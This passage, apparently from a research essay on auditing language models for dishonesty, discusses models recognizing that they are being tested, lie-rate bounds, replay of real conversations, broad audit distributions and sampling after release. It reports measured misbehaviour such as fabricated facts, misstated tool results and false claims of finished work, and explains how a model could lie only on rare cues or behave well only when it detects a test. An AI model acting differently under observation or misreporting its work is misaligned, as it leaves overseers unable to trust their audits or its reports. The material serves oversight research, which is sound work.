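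Newer models more often mention that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, the outside group that tested Astra for deception, found that the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the first of these settings. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and its short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. That applies to the 17 falsified labels in 10,000 runs described earlier. The AI news site Transformer points out that the true rate of recognition may be higher, because Astra puts less of its thinking into words than its predecessors did. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might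 be in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts, a figure based partly on evidence from inside the network.

The effect on the bound depends on how the model responds when it recognizes a test. Suppose it recognizes a share r of the audit prompts and answers all of those truthfully, but would otherwise lie on them as often as on the rest. The bound on its rate of lying in use is then 0.1%/(1 − r), which is 0.14% for r = 29% and 9% for r = 98.9%. If the model recognizes exactly the prompts it would otherwise lie on, the audit can miss all of its lies even if r is small.

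Measured effects on honesty have been smaller than this worst case. OpenAI states that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. Anthropic has tried to measure this influence by using activation steering to weaken a model's internal representation of being tested. For Claude Opus 4.6, steering led to modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions than in earlier models, which it still called modest.

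The evidence on the next model, Opus 4.8, is mixed. Anthropic's card describes concerning hints that the model knew it was being tested and reasoned about grading, though this appeared to have only modest effects on its behaviour. According to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the model voiced more test awareness than Opus 4.7 and Mythos, although one of Anthropic's automated audits suggested the opposite.

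A modest average effect is limited reassurance about rare lies, because these experiments can detect changes only in behaviour common enough to appear in their samples. If weakening test awareness raised a lie rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, tests with a few thousand samples would probably find no lies at either rate. Steering may also leave some test awareness in place. In Opus 4.6, it reduced the awareness the model put into words but had less effect on awareness it didn't express.

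### Auditing on real conversations

The most direct remedy is to draw the audit prompts from real use. In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. For ordinary chat, this largely removed the signs of a test. All three of their measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations.

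The researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The table gives cases per 100,000 answers for the categories closest to dishonesty. "Fabricated facts" means information that the model presents as true although its private reasoning indicates otherwise.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
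|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49 | 15 | 35 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |

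The forecast correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which nobody could have foreseen from the old model's rate. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. Its figure for the browser trick was 21 times too low. In five of the seven rows, the old model's rate was a more accurate prediction than the forecast.

Changes in the prompts caused less of this error than differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the tools behaved. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 also answer prompts from its own period of use. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product's software, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is fairly good evidence that a few months of ordinary change in users' prompts doesn't greatly change the rates of common kinds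 of misbehaviour. But those rates are averages over hundreds of thousands of conversations, so they don't provide an estimate of w, which depends on the most extreme prompt.

Replaying the work of coding agents is harder, because an unreleased model shouldn't act on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore have another model simulate the tools. At first, a judge comparing a real and a simulated ending mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulating model the original transcript, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services raised this to 49.5%. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart.

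The method worked less well for Astra. The judge picked Astra's simulated endings 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI considers the judge's figure more informative because the original traffic came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Awareness that didn't appear in either model's reasoning could still have affected the comparison.

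For a developer with access to user conversations, replay brings D much closer to U, but it can't include prompts that users haven't sent yet. A model whose cue for lying is a future date would pass every replay of past conversations. Williams and colleagues also excluded business accounts, outside software that calls the model, temporary chats and conversations with attached files from their sample. If a tool appears only in the excluded traffic, the audit provides no information about lies that depend on it.

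Replayed traffic still represents only risks above a certain prevalence, according to OpenAI's summary. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations, provided that their automated search finds every kind that appears at least ten times and that there were no more than ten new kinds.

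Outside auditors usually can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which are two to three years old. Across 19 categories and five OpenAI models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use. But the estimates were much worse for six categories that they associate with agents. These include the ones an audit of honesty would need most, such as fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and false claims about tools and completed work. They report raw errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for all kinds of misalignment, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

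### Broader prompts

Another remedy is to make the audit distribution broad enough to include the cue. Wu and Hilton suggest this for a model that checks for signs of whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. The tester would build a distribution "wide enough" to give every prompt that might occur in use some probability, however small, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output under that distribution.

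A distribution like this makes w finite, but w may be enormous. If some prompts are 10 million times as likely in use as in the broad distribution, the developer needs a falsehood rate below 1 in 10 billion on the broad distribution to guarantee a rate below 0.1% in use. Showing this by ordinary sampling would take about 30 billion answers with no falsehoods. Estimators based on activations might need far fewer samples, but their errors are still too large to support such a guarantee.

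Wu and Hilton also warn that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be so strict that a model could never meet it by accident. Falsehoods don't satisfy this requirement, because even a perfectly honest model would make some mistakes when given billions of strange prompts, and those mistakes would hide any lies. The approach is better suited to a narrow kind of lie that no honest model would tell, such as denying an action it has just taken, than to falsehoods in general.

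Auditing a mixture of prompts keeps a bound on ordinary use. If half the prompts come from real conversations and half from a broad distribution, w is at most 2 for prompts like the real ones. If an audit of 3,000 answers then finds no falsehoods, the bound for that kind of use is still 0.2%. The broad half may reveal cues that aren't too rare, but finding none there is little evidence against rarer ones.

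### Sampling after release

Once the model is in use, the developer can keep auditing random samples of its actual answers. These prompts come from U itself, so the distribution does not change. If the developer selects answers for the audit only after the model has written them, nothing in a prompt indicates that it belongs to the audit, though the model may still infer that someone could be monitoring everything.

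Each sample supports a bound only for the period it came from. If auditors check 3,000 answers a week for a year and find no falsehoods, the 156,000 answers together support a bound of about 0.002% on the average rate over that year, but no bound on the following week. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

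This kind of sampling also finds a problem only after users have received false answers. Suppose a new cue starts appearing in 2% of prompts, and the model lies on all of them. A daily sample of 100 answers has an 87% chance of including at least one lie on the first day. If the model gives a million answers a day, it will have told about 20,000 lies by the end of that day. A developer can then correct a chatbot, but a reference model may have shaped other models before anyone discovers the cue.
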